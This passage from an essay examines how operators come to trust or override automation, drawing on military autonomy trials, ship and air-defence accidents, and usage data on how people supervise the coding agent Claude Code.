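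In 2021 DARPA described how researchers at the University of Iowa were testing this in an L-29, a small two-seat jet trainer. A safety pilot in the front seat flew the aircraft by following cues from software, but the aircraft appeared to be under AI control. The pilot in the back worked on battle management tasks while the aircraft manoeuvred. Sensors recorded the rear pilot's physiological responses, and the researchers compared how often he looked outside to check on the aircraft with how long he spent on his tasks.

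The deception was sensible because it let researchers study trust before the software was safe enough to fly. Where a pilot looks also matters in itself, since time spent watching the autopilot is time not spent on the battle. But a pilot's glances are as hard to interpret as the coastguard officer's were, because he may look out only because the aircraft has just rolled upside down.

DARPA's April 2024 announcement was mostly about engineering, and it explained the method without giving results on trust. In September 2023, software had flown an X-62A, a modified F-16, against a crewed F-16. The team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, and the safety pilots on board never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights. That is encouraging about the software, but safety pilots are there to intervene when they see danger, so the fact that they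 didn't mostly shows that they saw none.

*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026), an Iowa study, also examines how pilots should divide their attention between "intelligent tactical autopilots" and other tasks. It looks for ways to adjust pilots' attention and trust without adding to their workload. This is a better aim than raising trust, because a pilot who never checks the autopilot would score high on trust but miss a serious mistake.

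### A wingman that turned the wrong way

The Air Force is now testing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly with crewed fighters and choose many of their own actions. One of the test pilots, writing in War on the Rocks in 2026, compared supervising such an aircraft to handling a dog.

On its first live flight, the shared software that will control these aircraft had to hold a given height and speed inside a defined area. It had to work out which way to turn to stay inside, whereas an ordinary autopilot would have followed a fixed rule. When the aircraft made what he calls an inappropriate turn, the test pilot overrode it and sent it onto a heading the team had planned in advance, to reduce the risk of a collision.

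He is more concerned about correct turns that look wrong. In his example, a patrol area loses one corner, and the aircraft cuts across instead of following the new boundary because that lets it cover more ground. Existing manuals teach crews to treat surprising behaviour as a malfunction. He warns that without better guidance, operators in combat will rely on their own intuition and reject anything they do not understand.

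That is close to the claim that people need an explanation before they can trust a machine, and he has done the job, but it is still a prediction. He says the turn he overrode was a bad one, so it is not an example of an operator rejecting a good decision. The F-16 units that first flew with Auto GCAS switched off offer some support for the claim, since pilots knew little about the system at the time. However, they also had practical reasons to turn it off when they flew close together.

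Rejecting surprises may be more reasonable than he suggests. Suppose an autonomous wingman makes 1,000 manoeuvres and 20 of them are wrong. All 20 surprise the operator, and so do 30 of the 980 right ones. The wingman is right 98 per cent of the time overall but only 60 per cent of the time when it surprises her. If a wrong manoeuvre could cause a collision and an override would only make the patrol slightly worse, she should override all 50 surprising manoeuvres.

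On the same figures, an explanation would be most useful for the manoeuvres that surprise the operator. By the rule from the yes-or-no example, explaining every manoeuvre would help only if she rejected wrong manoeuvres at more than 49 times the rate at which she rejected right ones, which very few people could achieve. For the surprises alone, the ratio is only 1.5. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, an explanation could therefore be worth showing for the 50 surprising manoeuvres and not for the other 950, but the designers would have to know which ones would surprise her.

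The test pilot asks for a manual on supervising this kind of software on any aircraft, rather than explanations in flight. The manual would classify each task by how hard it is for the software, not for a person. It would give probabilities instead of relying on instinct, and would account for how much attention the operator can spare. Crews would also compare the conditions they expect that day with those in which the software was trained. An entry such as "surprising turns near a boundary are right six times in ten" gives the software's track record in a particular situation, which operators could learn on the ground.

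Frank Kendall, a former secretary of the Air Force, puts more weight on experience. *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026) reports that he told an event in July 2026 that operators have to "accumulate a basis for trust over time" through simulations and exercises. The F-16 pilots are a good precedent, since practising the recovery made them familiar with it. Kendall's own trust grew faster. After an hour in the X-62A in May 2024, he said he would trust the software to decide whether to launch weapons, according to the Associated Press. An hour of manoeuvres is almost no evidence of how well the software would choose when to fire, though it is good evidence of how well it flies.

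In a simulator, crews can practise for rare failures that would be too dangerous to stage in the air, but only those that somebody thought to program. The manual and the simulator would work better together. An operator would learn what the software usually does from hours in the simulator, and would learn from the manual when real conditions differ from those she practised in.

A trial at the US Air Force Test Pilot School may eventually add some figures, although it tests an adviser, not an autonomous aircraft. FlightGlobal describes an iPad assistant, developed at Stanford University, that searches manuals and checklists when something goes wrong and returns guidance within seconds. Twenty-four test pilot students flew a Learjet with and without it while researchers measured their workload, decisions and ability to diagnose ambiguous faults. The researchers also tested it in a simulator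 on failures too dangerous to attempt in flight. They were still analysing the results in January 2026.

The same students flew with and without the assistant, so the trial should show whether it helps. The trial will not isolate the effect of explanations, because the assistant gave every student the same kind of guidance. A third set of flights, in which the assistant named the right checklist without supporting text, would have tested that effect.

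### What crews did not understand before two accidents

Accidents offer a different kind of evidence, because investigators can reconstruct what the crew knew and when. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 1997 report on the grounding of the Royal Majesty, the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose soon after the ship left Bermuda for Boston in June 1995. The receiver began to estimate the ship's position from its speed and heading, without allowing for wind and current. It gave a brief alarm and displayed small letters to mark the change. The autopilot kept steering by the estimates. About 34 hours after leaving port, the ship ran onto a shoal near Nantucket, 17 miles off course.

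The officers did not realise that the position on the screen had become an estimate. They needed a status message, such as "no satellite signal for six hours, position estimated", in letters large enough to notice, and there was plenty of time to give them one. An explanation of the autopilot's decisions would not have alerted them. If an officer had asked why it was steering a particular course, an answer faithful to how it reached that decision would have been that the ship was on its planned route and this heading would keep it there, which would have reassured him.

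He could also have taken about a minute to compare the GPS position with that from the ship's second radio navigation receiver, which was still accurate. In terms of the earlier inequality, the officers behaved as if q, the chance that the machine was wrong, was too small to justify even a quick check. They probably trusted GPS because it had worked well on earlier voyages. A good track record is a reason to trust a machine while it is working as before, but the officers did not notice that the GPS had stopped doing so.

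During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the Tornado shootdown found that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The system's criteria for recognising such missiles were very broad, and the Tornado's identification signal was not working. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms.

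A minute is enough time to read an explanation. Suppose the screen had shown that the object was descending fast towards the battery and had not answered the identification signal. Both statements would have been accurate, and the crew would probably have fired with more confidence. They did not know that the system's criteria could also fit a friendly jet coming in to land. They could have learned this in training months earlier, and the same explanation might then have made them hesitate.

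Crews also needed to know how rare real missiles were. The Defense Science Board reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had made some 41,000 flights, compared with nine engagements with enemy ballistic missiles. If a battery network misclassified only one friendly flight in 4,000 as a missile, it would produce about ten false alarms, slightly more than the number of real missiles. The panel criticised a largely automatic way of operating that had taught crews to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more control and changing both the displays and the training.

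Both accidents involved too much reliance on a machine. The US military slides that describe pilots' resistance to Auto GCAS also discuss an example of the opposite problem, the crash of a Black Hawk helicopter that killed seven US Marines and four Louisiana guardsmen. Under the heading for that crash, ASASI lists the question of why crews are reluctant to use automation. A reassuring explanation might have helped in a case like that but done harm on the Royal Majesty.

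Accident investigations are limited as evidence about trust because they don't cover the voyages that went well. Suppose the officers on 200 ships never compared their two receivers, and one ship ran aground. Investigators would rightly criticise that ship's officers, but they couldn't tell from one grounding how much comparing the receivers reduces the risk. Investigators also know the outcome, so a small warning on a screen looks more obvious to them than it did to a tired officer at night.

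### Letting AI agents act without approval

Software agents now provide usage data on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people use Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software on a user's computer. By default it asks permission before many of its actions, but users can let it proceed without asking. New users did this throughout about 20 per cent of their sessions, and experienced users throughout over 40 per cent.

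Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns against 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble, as a supervisor does with a colleague whose work she knows. Someone who counted only their approvals would conclude that they had become careless, or suspicious of the agent if he counted only their interruptions.

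The agent describes its work to new and experienced users alike, so the descriptions alone cannot explain why the two groups differ. Experience with the agent's results is a more likely cause, but people who distrusted it may also have given up early, which would leave a more trusting group among the experienced users even if nobody's trust had grown. Experienced users may also choose different tasks or write better instructions. Turning off permission requests is a form of reliance, and it may come from impatience as easily as from trust.

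The stakes are usually low as well. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents take through its public programming interface are irreversible. A programmer can normally undo a bad change to her code, while an officer cannot undo a search that missed a boat. But software companies can run experiments that air forces and navies hardly can. Anthropic could hide the agent's stated reasons from a random half of new users, show both halves the same results, and see which half stops requiring approval sooner and which catches more of the agent's mistakes.
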